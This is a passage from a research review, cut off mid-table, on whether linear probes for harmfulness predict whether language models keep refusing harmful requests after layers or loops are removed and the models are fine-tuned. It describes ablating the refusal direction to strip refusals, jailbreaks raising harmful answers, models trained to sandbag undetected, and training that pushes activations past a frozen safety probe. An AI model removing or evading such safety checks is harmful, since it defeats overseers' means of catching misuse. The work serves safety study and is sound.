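A selective probe can still detect information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained another set on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

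Probes for tense did about equally well on both. For one encoder, accuracy was 82.9% after training on mixed tenses and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone, where chance was 50%. The team repeated the comparison for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Across four encoders and three properties, probe accuracy never fell by more than 2.6 points when the encoder's training task didn't require the property.

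Most of the encoders' information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors they started with, and training on the later task did not remove it. When the same encoder started with random vectors, its score for tense fell to about 61%. Information about harmfulness in chat models may also come from earlier training, since it can already be decoded from base models.

A final experiment used strings of the letters a and b. The model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the team inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, and more easily in wider models. These encoders are tiny by current standards. A modern residual stream has thousands of coordinates, so it has even more room for details that the model doesn't need.

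### Removing a property and measuring behaviour

A more direct test of use is to delete the property and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to the final vectors from which BERT predicts words. They used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions it relies on, and repeats this on what remains until no classifier does more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

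BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
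| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's performance by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by about 4, so BERT appears to use that information. Phrase boundaries were easy to read, but removing them did not lower performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the drop in performance after removal.

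BERT could see the word it was predicting in this test. When the team hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower its score slightly, by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends. Whether a model uses information can therefore depend on the input, so a result for plainly worded harmful requests may not hold for disguised ones.

The top row of the table shows a problem with the method. BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so deleting 738 directions leaves almost nothing, whatever those directions encode. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment for three of the properties and compares INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. *Mean projection* removes one direction for each label, running from the average of all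 other examples to the average of the examples with that label. *LEACE* provably deletes all linear information about the property. Each cell below gives the word accuracy after targeted removal, then after random removal of the same size.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
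| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. The gentler methods show that BERT uses all three, but much less than the original experiment suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, not 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. The original finding that removing phrase boundaries does no harm probably stands, since INLP tends to remove too much and still did no harm.

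Ablating a single direction can instead remove too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains this with a vector that stores the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$. Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate and a researcher deletes it. The vector becomes $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second coordinate. If the model was reading the first coordinate, its behaviour collapses even though the information is still there. If it was reading the second, its behaviour stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model never needed $y$.

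Jiang tested whether the information that probes can read is also used, in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction lowered the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions until a probe failed, or until 100 of the 128 were gone, lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 4%. The models therefore relied on information that had seemed unused when only one direction was removed.

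The refusal direction is less exposed to this problem than a probe's direction. It is a difference between two averages, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, and removing it makes the averages coincide:

$$(I - \hat r\hat r^\top)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0.$$

This is mean projection with two labels, and it leaves little information that a linear classifier can use. But the equation holds only at the layer and token position where the researcher computed the averages, so it is still worth refitting a probe after the ablation to check.

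Jiang also found that probe accuracy and ablation damage peaked at different layers. In a 12-layer Pythia model fine-tuned to track how deeply brackets are nested, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, while ablation hurt most at layer 7. The peak damage varied widely between runs, averaging 30 points with a standard deviation of 19, but every pretrained model in the comparison showed the same mismatch. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be a poor guide to how many layers a developer should keep.

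A probe's weights are also a poor guide to what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a truth probe. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Only 22 of the 200 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, against 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for 16 random ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that removing the features exclusive to the probe in Llama 3.2 1B flipped no predictions.

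### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Refusal shows a similar split. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template that follows it, especially for prompts that a model handles wrongly.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model encodes harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template. When the model answered a harmful prompt, its representation of that prompt was close at the end of the instruction to those of harmful prompts it refused, but close at the end of the template to those of harmless prompts it answered. When the model refused a harmless prompt, the representation was close to those of answered harmless prompts at the first position and to those of refused harmful prompts at the second.

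A developer who labels prompts as harmful or harmless but takes the activations from the end of the template may be measuring refusal without knowing it. If the original model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, the developer can't detect the mistake from the probe's score.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. To test what each direction does, the team added a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction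 therefore seems to favour negative answers whatever the request, so the unchanged answer about the cake is weak evidence that the model's judgement of harm was unaffected. A tendency to refuse is a less likely explanation for the harmfulness direction's effect, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal.

These results favour a separate probe for each of the two signals, but the way an instruction ends can confound the harmfulness probe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also measured a harm direction at the end of the instruction, and in 71 of 75 pretraining runs the measurements depended on which token came last. In its data, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so a probe at this position can score well by detecting a final punctuation mark. The steering results of Zhao and colleagues would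 be hard to explain that way, but the prompts used to fit such a probe should all have the same kind of ending.

Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its harmfulness signal, so a forecast based on that signal alone could miss the loss of refusal. *HARC* (2026) responds to the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions by fine-tuning models to couple them. In a model trained that way, a harmfulness probe might predict refusal better.

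### A necessity check for safety directions

An informal 2026 experiment applied the removal test to safety directions for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in several model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. For each behaviour, it computed one direction from the difference of two averages and another from a logistic probe. It then tested whether each direction could detect the behaviour, whether pushing the activations along it changed the behaviour, and whether projecting it out did. Pushing can show that a direction is able to influence the model, but not that the model relies on it.

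Most of the directions detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but the removal test gave mixed results:

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of averages | Removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | reduces refusal | reduces refusal |
| Gemma 2, refusal | raises refusal by 3 points | reduces refusal |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | reduces sycophancy | no effect |
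| Mistral 7B, refusal | fails | fails at three of four checkpoints |

The proposed explanation is that a difference of averages also includes incidental differences between the two groups of prompts, such as length or formality. The correction was to remove the direction along which prompts within a group vary most, then recompute the difference of averages. On Gemma 2, ablating the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 points.

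The procedure treats a cosine similarity below 0.80 between the original and corrected directions as a warning sign and uses the corrected direction. Otherwise, it keeps the original. It then ablates the chosen direction and accepts it only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. In 22 test cases, it found a working direction in all 17 where one existed and raised an alarm in the other 5.

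That record is weaker evidence than it appears, because the threshold was fitted to the same cases, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have sorted them identically. The check also covers only two behaviours and only linear directions. Later layers may rebuild a signal that the ablation removed, making a direction the model uses appear unused. Arditi and colleagues guard against this by ablating at every layer. This possible repair also matters to a developer who plans to prune, because pruning may delete the layers that would rebuild the signal.

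### Probes that learn wording instead of harm

A probe may also fail to read harmfulness in the first place. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using ordinary instructions as the benign class. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B that scored 99.5% on the held-out prompts flagged only 29% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and one on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of them.

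Those figures depend on a fixed threshold, which may not suit new data. The team's other experiments are better evidence that the probes had learned to detect wording.

GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the benign but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, usually above 95%, so a probe could do well on those datasets without detecting anything deeper.

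When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset tested, so they could make a distinction that the probes had missed.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to probing itself, because logistic regression and perceptrons failed in the same way as their support vector machines. But all these classifiers were trained on data in which form and harm went together, so nothing in the data favoured learning harm over form. This is the same situation as in the fine-tuning experiments of Lovering and colleagues. *The Illusion of Intent* trains probes on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and a small pilot study found these probes more robust. This suggests that the training data is at least part of the cause.

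The same work reports that the AUROC of ordinary safety probes falls from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words are removed. A score that far below chance means the probe ranks harmful prompts below benign ones, so removing the words must have introduced a misleading cue.

### What a low or a high score is worth

Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. For refusal, failing to find the signal with a probe should then be a strong warning, while finding it should be only weak reassurance.

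Elazar and colleagues state without qualification that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. Jiang found an exception in one run. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, where chance was 0.5, but the model still solved its task well. The information may have survived in a form that no linear probe can read. This was one run in 60, so such exceptions may be rare.

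Faulty probes are a more common problem. Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of the harmful prompts in new datasets, even though the models could classify them when asked. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined models trained to underperform on purpose without mentioning it, and its probe detected this behaviour barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51). A frozen probe can also become misleading as the model changes. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* trained models against a frozen probe and found that their activations moved across its decision boundary, while harmfulness remained linearly readable and the outputs remained largely harmful.

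A low score is therefore a strong warning only if the probe is sound. A developer can check this by fitting a new probe on varied data, trying several token positions, and asking the original model whether the prompts are harmful. If the model answers accurately but no probe at the cut can detect harmfulness, the layers above the cut probably compute it, and deleting them is risky.

The case for treating a high probe score as weak reassurance is stronger, but the score still has some value. BERT used at least some of the properties that were easy to read. In Jiang's small models, which were trained on exactly the property that the probes measured, nearly all the readable information was essential. Training a chat model to refuse likewise encourages it to use information about harmfulness, so a high score makes it plausible that the original model does, but is much weaker evidence that a pruned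 and fine-tuned version will.

The size of the asymmetry depends on how often the score is high in models that have lost their refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of pruned models keep refusing. Suppose also that the original model's probe score at the cut is high in 98% of those cases and in 90% of the cases where refusal is lost. Then

$$P(\text{keeps refusing} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.98}{0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.90} \approx 0.81,$$

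$$P(\text{keeps refusing} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.10} \approx 0.44.$$

A high probe score raises the predicted chance that refusals survive from 80% to 81%, and a low score reduces it to 44%. But low scores would occur in fewer than 4% of cases, so the probe would give no warning for nine out of ten models that lose their refusals.

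## Refusal when a model runs with fewer loops or layers

In the calculation above, a hypothetical probe still scored high on nine out of ten models that lose their refusals. Azizi and colleagues found real models where this happens. They measured how well a probe detects harmfulness, how well the model solves maths problems and how reliably it refuses, each at several depths of the same model. The results differed between models that apply the same layers repeatedly and the ordinary models used as a control.

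### Models that reuse their layers

A *recurrent-depth* or looped model applies one block of layers several times, each time to its own previous output. If $h_k$ is the internal state after $k$ loops and $x$ is the input, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \qquad k = 0, \dots, r-1,$$

and an output head turns $h_r$ into a prediction of the next token. The weights in $f$ are the same in every loop, so whoever runs the model can choose $r$, and fewer loops cost less.

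Most of the experiments use Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained Ouro to run four loops and released versions with extra reasoning training under the name "Thinking" (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). Each loop runs the same block, which has 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger (*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, 2026). At four loops, the smaller model therefore applies 96 layers. Running it for two loops gives the same result as deleting the last 48.

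In that sense, running fewer loops is a form of layer pruning. But no weights change and no fine-tuning follows, so the experiment tests whether the refusal signal can be read and used after fewer loops, not whether it persists through those changes. Ouro is also better prepared for running fewer loops than an ordinary model is for losing layers, because its pretraining computed a next-token loss after every loop. This trained the output head to produce text from $h_1$ and $h_2$ as well as from $h_4$. Ordinary pretraining doesn't train the output head on the middle layers.

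### Measuring refusal at reduced depth

The test set has 260 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, AdvBench and XSTest, and 200 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench and XSTest. A guard model judges whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and a search for stock refusal phrases supplements its verdict. Accuracy on 120 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K measures task ability.

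The filter for broken text, described earlier, is essential when the model runs with only one loop. When asked how to get around plagiarism detection, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking wrote about "the use of bypassing bypasses" and then repeated ".com" more than 180 times. The guard model scored this as harmful compliance because the response stayed on topic and contained no refusal.

Depth also changes how long the answers are, so Azizi and colleagues measured refusal in four ways:

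1. They let the model answer freely up to a fixed number of tokens.
2. They cut off any reasoning after a set length and scored only the answer that followed.
3. They shortened each prompt's answers to the length of the shortest one at any depth.
4. They generated no text and compared the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a refusal.

The probe is a logistic classifier trained on the last token's state after each loop and tested by cross-validation on 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. Azizi and colleagues report no lexical baseline, and the set has no harmless counterparts to the AdvBench prompts, so differences in wording may account for part of the probe's score at every depth.

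### What the missing loops remove

The table shows the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Safety figures count only answers that pass the filter.

| Loops | Probe AUROC | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy | Answers to harmful prompts that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.967 | +0.133 | 62.2% | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| 2 | 0.987 | +0.644 | 20.5% | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 0.988 | +0.785 | 5.4% | 79.2% | 99.6% |
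| 4 | 0.986 | +0.827 | 3.8% | 77.5% | 100% |

After one loop, the probe detects harmfulness almost as well as at full depth, but the refusal gap has fallen to about a sixth. The one-loop row is based on only 98 answers to harmful prompts, and a larger guard model measured harmful compliance at 46.9%, not 62.2%. The two-loop row is more reliable because nearly all the answers are intact. At half depth, the model keeps 89% of its maths accuracy, while harmful compliance rises more than fivefold. The larger guard model found a sixfold rise, from 2.7% to 16.3%.

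Ordinary benchmarks could easily miss an increase in harmful compliance when a model runs with fewer loops. On Ouro-1.4B, the version without extra reasoning training, harmful compliance rose from 7.9% to 23.6% at two loops. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), which studies compression of looped models, reports that the same model's task accuracy was 79.5% with two loops and 77.0% with four.

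Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's refusal gap fell only slightly at half depth, from 0.834 to 0.801. At one loop, its harmful compliance rose from 3.5% to 34.4%, and 96% of its answers to harmful prompts were still intact. Its probe AUROC barely changed, from 0.989 to 0.982.

Azizi and colleagues also argue that refusal falls faster than task ability. At one loop, this held in all three models where they compared the two, but the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The difference between the probe and refusal is much larger and appears in all three models.

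The three measurements that use generated text agree closely at two loops and above, but the fourth gives less support. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking preferred the complying sentence on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and on 77.0% at one loop, while its preference on harmless prompts hardly changed. On Ouro-1.4B, the average probability shifted towards compliance on harmful prompts, but the share on which the model preferred the complying sentence did not rise. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect.

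Fewer loops do not always make a model less safe. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested Ouro on four sets of harmful prompts with a different judge. At one, two, three and four loops, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 25.9%, 39.3%, 26.9% and 24.4% of the prompts. Two loops, or half depth, was again much worse than full depth, but one loop was only slightly worse, perhaps because this judge does not count vague or minimal answers as harmful. The larger model gave fewer harmful answers at two loops (21.7%) than at four (28.3%). With jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusal), the smaller model's rate of harmful answers rose from 29.9% at one loop to 61.1% at four. A forecast for plain requests may therefore be wrong for jailbreaks.

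### A refusal direction that settles late

Zhu, Wang and colleagues, who developed Ouro, had already noticed that it gives fewer harmful answers as the number of loops increases. They projected the model's internal states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts onto the directions in which those states vary most. The two groups became easier to separate with more loops, and most unsafe answers came from prompts near the boundary between the groups. The researchers suggest that the model gives unsafe answers when it has trouble distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

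The probe results are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, since a classifier can separate the groups after one loop. A projection onto the directions of greatest variation can hide a difference along another direction. Azizi and colleagues propose that the information separating the groups is present early, but the refusal direction takes longer to stabilize. They compared the refusal direction after each loop with the direction at full depth. After one loop, the cosine similarity was already 0.842 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, but only 0.486 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.412 for Ouro-1.4B.

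In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, harmfulness is readable from the one-loop state, but less so along the direction associated with refusal at full depth. That direction gives an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.967 for a probe fitted to the one-loop state.

Two interventions test whether the direction affects behaviour. Ablating it at full depth lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% on Ouro-1.4B. The effect was much smaller on the other two models, where refusal fell from 98% to 75% on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The evidence for the explanation is therefore strong only on Ouro-1.4B, but the weaker results don't rule it out, because Jiang's experiments showed that a model may use information that remains after one direction is removed.

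The second intervention added the full-depth direction to the state at one loop. On Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 32% to 91% and refusal of harmless ones from 49% to 69%, which moved the refusal gap from −0.170 to +0.220. A random direction of the same length moved it only to −0.050. On the other two models, the added direction raised both kinds of refusal by similar amounts, so the models refused more without distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts any better.

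Later loops can change other decisions too. Zhu, Wang and colleagues asked Ouro-1.4B whether pairs of questions had the same meaning. Probes on the model's state at the end of one loop did not reliably predict its answer after the next loop, and only 36.1% of its answers after two loops matched its answers after four.

### Whether the cosine would forecast better

Of the three models, the one whose direction settled earliest also lost the least refusal. Azizi and colleagues present this as a pattern, but three models are weak evidence for one.

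| Model at one loop | Probe AUROC | Cosine with full-depth direction | Share of refusal gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.412 | 0.36 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.486 | 0.16 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.842 | 0.56 |

The cosine and the probe both correctly rank the largest model first but put the other two in the wrong order.

Including the results at two and three loops gives nine shortened settings. Across these, the rank correlation with the share of the refusal gap kept is 0.88 for the cosine and 0.78 for the probe. The loop count alone gives 0.90, so neither measure has been shown to add anything to knowing how much of the model remains. The cosine does have the practical advantage of a wider range, from 0.41 to almost 1 across the nine settings. The probe's AUROC stays between 0.960 and 0.988, and a developer would probably read every value in that range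 as excellent.

Computing the cosine could also require the work that a forecast is supposed to avoid. The direction depends on which prompts the model refused, so if those labels have to come from the shortened model, the developer must first generate and grade its answers.

Another simulation by Azizi and colleagues shows the limit of what any harmfulness probe could achieve by choosing a depth for each request. One system was given the true label of every prompt, as a perfect harmfulness probe would provide, and could use one depth for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. With an average of two loops on Ouro-1.4B, its refusal gap was 0.534, the same as running two loops on every prompt. A second system was given the outcome of each prompt at each depth, and it reached 0.896 with an average of about 1.5 loops. The depth needed varies from prompt to prompt and can't be determined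 from the harmfulness label.

### The same cut in ordinary models

To test whether reduced computation alone explains the results, Azizi and colleagues also removed layers from two 28-layer *dense* models, which here means models in which every layer has its own weights. They did not heal the models afterwards.

| Model | Layers kept | Answers to harmful prompts that pass the filter | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
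|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 99.6% | +0.750 | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 98.1% | +0.731 | 9.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 | 35.0% | +0.670 | 14.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24 | 14.2% | +0.443 | 27.0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 100% | +0.540 | 0.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27 | 72.3% | +0.437 | 0.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26 | 44.2% | +0.394 | 0.9% | 14.2% |

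With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 0.894 of its refusal gap and 0.625 of its maths accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.075 to 0.468, excludes zero. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, run with one loop, kept less of its refusal gap (0.161) than of its maths accuracy (0.398). Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal is the last ability a dense model loses and the first a recurrent model loses.

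That conclusion is less certain for the dense model than the interval suggests. About two-thirds of the two-layer model's answers to harmful prompts were broken. The filter excludes broken answers from the refusal gap, but GSM8K accuracy has no filter and counts a broken maths answer as wrong, which favours refusal in the comparison. The filter may also keep refusals more often than other answers, because a one-sentence refusal is too short to contain much repetition. In Ouro, the same bias works against the reported result, which makes that result more convincing.

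The one-layer cut to Qwen3-1.7B avoids most of this problem, since 98% of the cut model's answers passed the filter. The model kept 0.975 of its refusal gap and 0.864 of its maths accuracy, but the interval for the difference between these two figures includes zero. A safer reading of the control is that no cut produced a dense model that still worked well but had stopped refusing.

The probe could not have predicted how badly the dense models would perform with fewer layers. At half depth, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.975, slightly higher than the 0.967 at full depth. But the half-depth model solved fewer than 1% of the maths problems, and the guard model labelled 98% of its answers to harmless prompts as refusals. The shallowest version of Qwen3-1.7B wrote strings of word fragments, which the guard model also labelled as refusals.

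Choosing the layers more carefully does not prevent this kind of collapse if no healing follows. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested Llama 3 8B with 8 of its 32 layers removed by the ShortGPT method. On a set of disguised harmful requests, 98% of the pruned model's answers were repetitive loops, yet an automatic judge rated 60% of all its answers unsafe, compared with 8% for the full model. Without a filter for broken text, that increase would look like a loss of refusal in a working model.

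### Dense models that stay fluent and stop refusing

Li and Harris also report results that complicate the contrast between the two kinds of model. They tested FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B with a small trained router that lets each token skip some of the top 16 layers. It solved 65.7% of GSM8K problems, against 70.4% for the full model, and only 4% of its answers to the disguised requests fell into repetitive loops. But it gave harmful answers to 41.7% of those requests, against 8.3% for the full model. A dense model running fewer layers can therefore keep working but lose much of its refusal. On StrongREJECT, whose requests are plain, harmful answers rose only from 0.3% to 1.6%.

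Skipping layers caused most of the loss of refusal. When Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run every layer, its rate of harmful answers to the disguised requests fell to 7.6%. Running the skipped layers only while the model processed the prompt lowered the rate to 9.6%, but running them only while it wrote the answer lowered it to 36.4%. This suggests that the skipped layers matter mainly before the model begins its answer.

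A probe could again detect harmfulness below the skipped layers, with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. When Li and Harris skipped one later layer for a prompt that the model had refused, the refusal became a harmful answer in 6 cases and survived in 170. This is consistent with the small effect of removing one layer from Qwen3-1.7B. Skipping many layers at once was far more damaging.

Which layers can be removed safely could also depend on where in the model refusal arises, but the evidence is mixed. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved weights from models that refuse into counterparts that don't, and found that layers 8 to 11 transferred refusal best. If that is typical, removing one or two of the top layers should do little harm to refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in which each token uses only some of the weights, and found that the change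 in activations accompanying refusal grows towards the last layers. Removing layers near the top of such a model would be riskier.

Training may explain the results better than whether a model is dense or looped. Ouro's pretraining taught it to write fluently at every loop count, and FlexiDepth's router learned to skip layers while preserving task performance. As far as these studies describe it, neither kind of training rewarded refusal on the shortened path. The pruned Qwen models had no training on the shortened path, and their language broke down first. If this explanation is right, further training of a pruned model on ordinary text could restore its fluency without restoring its refusals.

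### Safety training at random depths

Training the shortened path to refuse is an obvious remedy. Azizi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Ouro-1.4B on 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals, along with 600 ordinary instructions and 600 maths problems. Let $L^{(k)}$ be the training loss when the model answers after $k$ loops. Standard safety training minimises only the loss at full depth, whereas the alternative draws a loop count at random for each example:

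$$L_{\text{final}} = L^{(4)}, \qquad L_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\{1,2,3,4\}}\big[L^{(k)}\big].$$

Each pair of figures below gives the result of final-loop training first and of random-loop training second, averaged over three training runs.

| Loops | Refusal gap | Over-refusal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.066 / +0.430 | 89.9% / 54.9% | 33.1% / 29.4% |
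| 2 | +0.614 / +0.693 | 36.2% / 28.3% | 63.9% / 61.9% |
| 4 | +0.765 / +0.796 | 20.3% / 17.4% | 78.9% / 75.0% |

Both methods kept harmful compliance below 3% at every depth. At one loop, final-loop training did this by refusing nearly everything, while random-loop training made the model much better at telling harmful from harmless requests. Across three runs, the two methods' ranges for the refusal gap did not overlap at one loop, but they did at two, where random-loop training had a smaller advantage. Even the random-loop model refused more than half of the harmless prompts at one loop, so few developers would want to run it at that depth.

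Azizi and colleagues repeated the comparison on Huginn-0125, a looped model that repeats only its middle block and averaged 32 repetitions in training. With final-loop training, harmful compliance was 3.1% at 32 loops and 19.4% at four. Random-loop training kept it at or below 4.0% at every loop count, but the model also refused more harmless prompts. Its refusal gap was smaller than with final-loop training at every loop count from four up, for example 0.379 against 0.453 at four.

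Training at every loop is not enough by itself to make a model safe at every depth. Wang, Qi and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and compared a loss at the last loop with an average over all four. Averaged across depths, the smaller Ouro gave harmful answers to 17.7% of plain requests after last-loop training and 19.6% after training at every loop. Their own method gives loops two to four a few parameters of their own and also trains on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. It reduced harmful answers to 0.3% or less at those three depths, but the model refused 51.6% of safe XSTest prompts at two loops. The first loop, which had no added parameters, still had the highest rate of harmful answers, at 15.0%.

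Azizi and colleagues compared two adapters that started from the same released model, so a probe run on that model before safety training would give the same forecast for both. They do not report probe scores for the models after training, so it is unclear whether a probe run then could have told the two adapters apart.

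## Refusal after layers are removed and the model is fine-tuned again

Developers who remove layers from a model normally heal it (fine-tune it again) before release, so the healed model's refusals are the ones that matter. Dhoka and colleagues measured refusal in four small chat models before pruning, after pruning, and after healing on several mixtures of data. They trained no probes, but their results show what a probe would have to predict.

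### Four pruned models

The models have 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The team chose which layers to delete by Block Influence, calculated on 126 examples of healing data. Of these, 21 came from a pool of safety data that mixes harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Harmful prompts therefore had some effect on the choice of layers, but evidently not enough to protect refusal.

The team wanted damage they could still measure, so they removed only 2 of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Removing 4 had left five of the six abilities they tested no better than chance. Across the models, the cuts range from 12.5% to 25% of the layers, so a difference between two models may reflect only the size of the cut.

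The refusal test uses 100 unsafe and 100 benign prompts from XSTest. An answer counts as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one of 27 stock phrases. To check this rule, one member of the team labelled 240 answers without knowing which model had written them. The rule matched 92% of the labels and missed about one refusal in eight. An earlier version also missed refusals containing a curly apostrophe, which Llama 3.2 uses, but the team fixed this before computing the published figures.

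Before pruning, the four models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts. After pruning, they refused 29% to 51%.

The safety score fell much less than that. It averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, $R$, with the share of benign prompts that the model answers, $1-O$, where $O$ is over-refusal:

$$S = \frac{R + (1 - O)}{2} = \frac{1 + (R - O)}{2}.$$

A model that refuses nothing at all scores 0.5. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.73, so if pruning had removed every one of its refusals, it would still have "retained" 68% of its safety. Dhoka and colleagues correct for this by subtracting 0.5 from both scores before dividing:

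$$\frac{S_{\text{pruned}} - 0.5}{S_{\text{original}} - 0.5} = \frac{(R - O)_{\text{pruned}}}{(R - O)_{\text{original}}}.$$

The corrected figure therefore equals the share of the refusal gap that the model keeps. The gaps in the table follow from the published scores.

| Model | Layers removed | Safety score kept | Refusal gap before | Refusal gap after | Share of gap kept |
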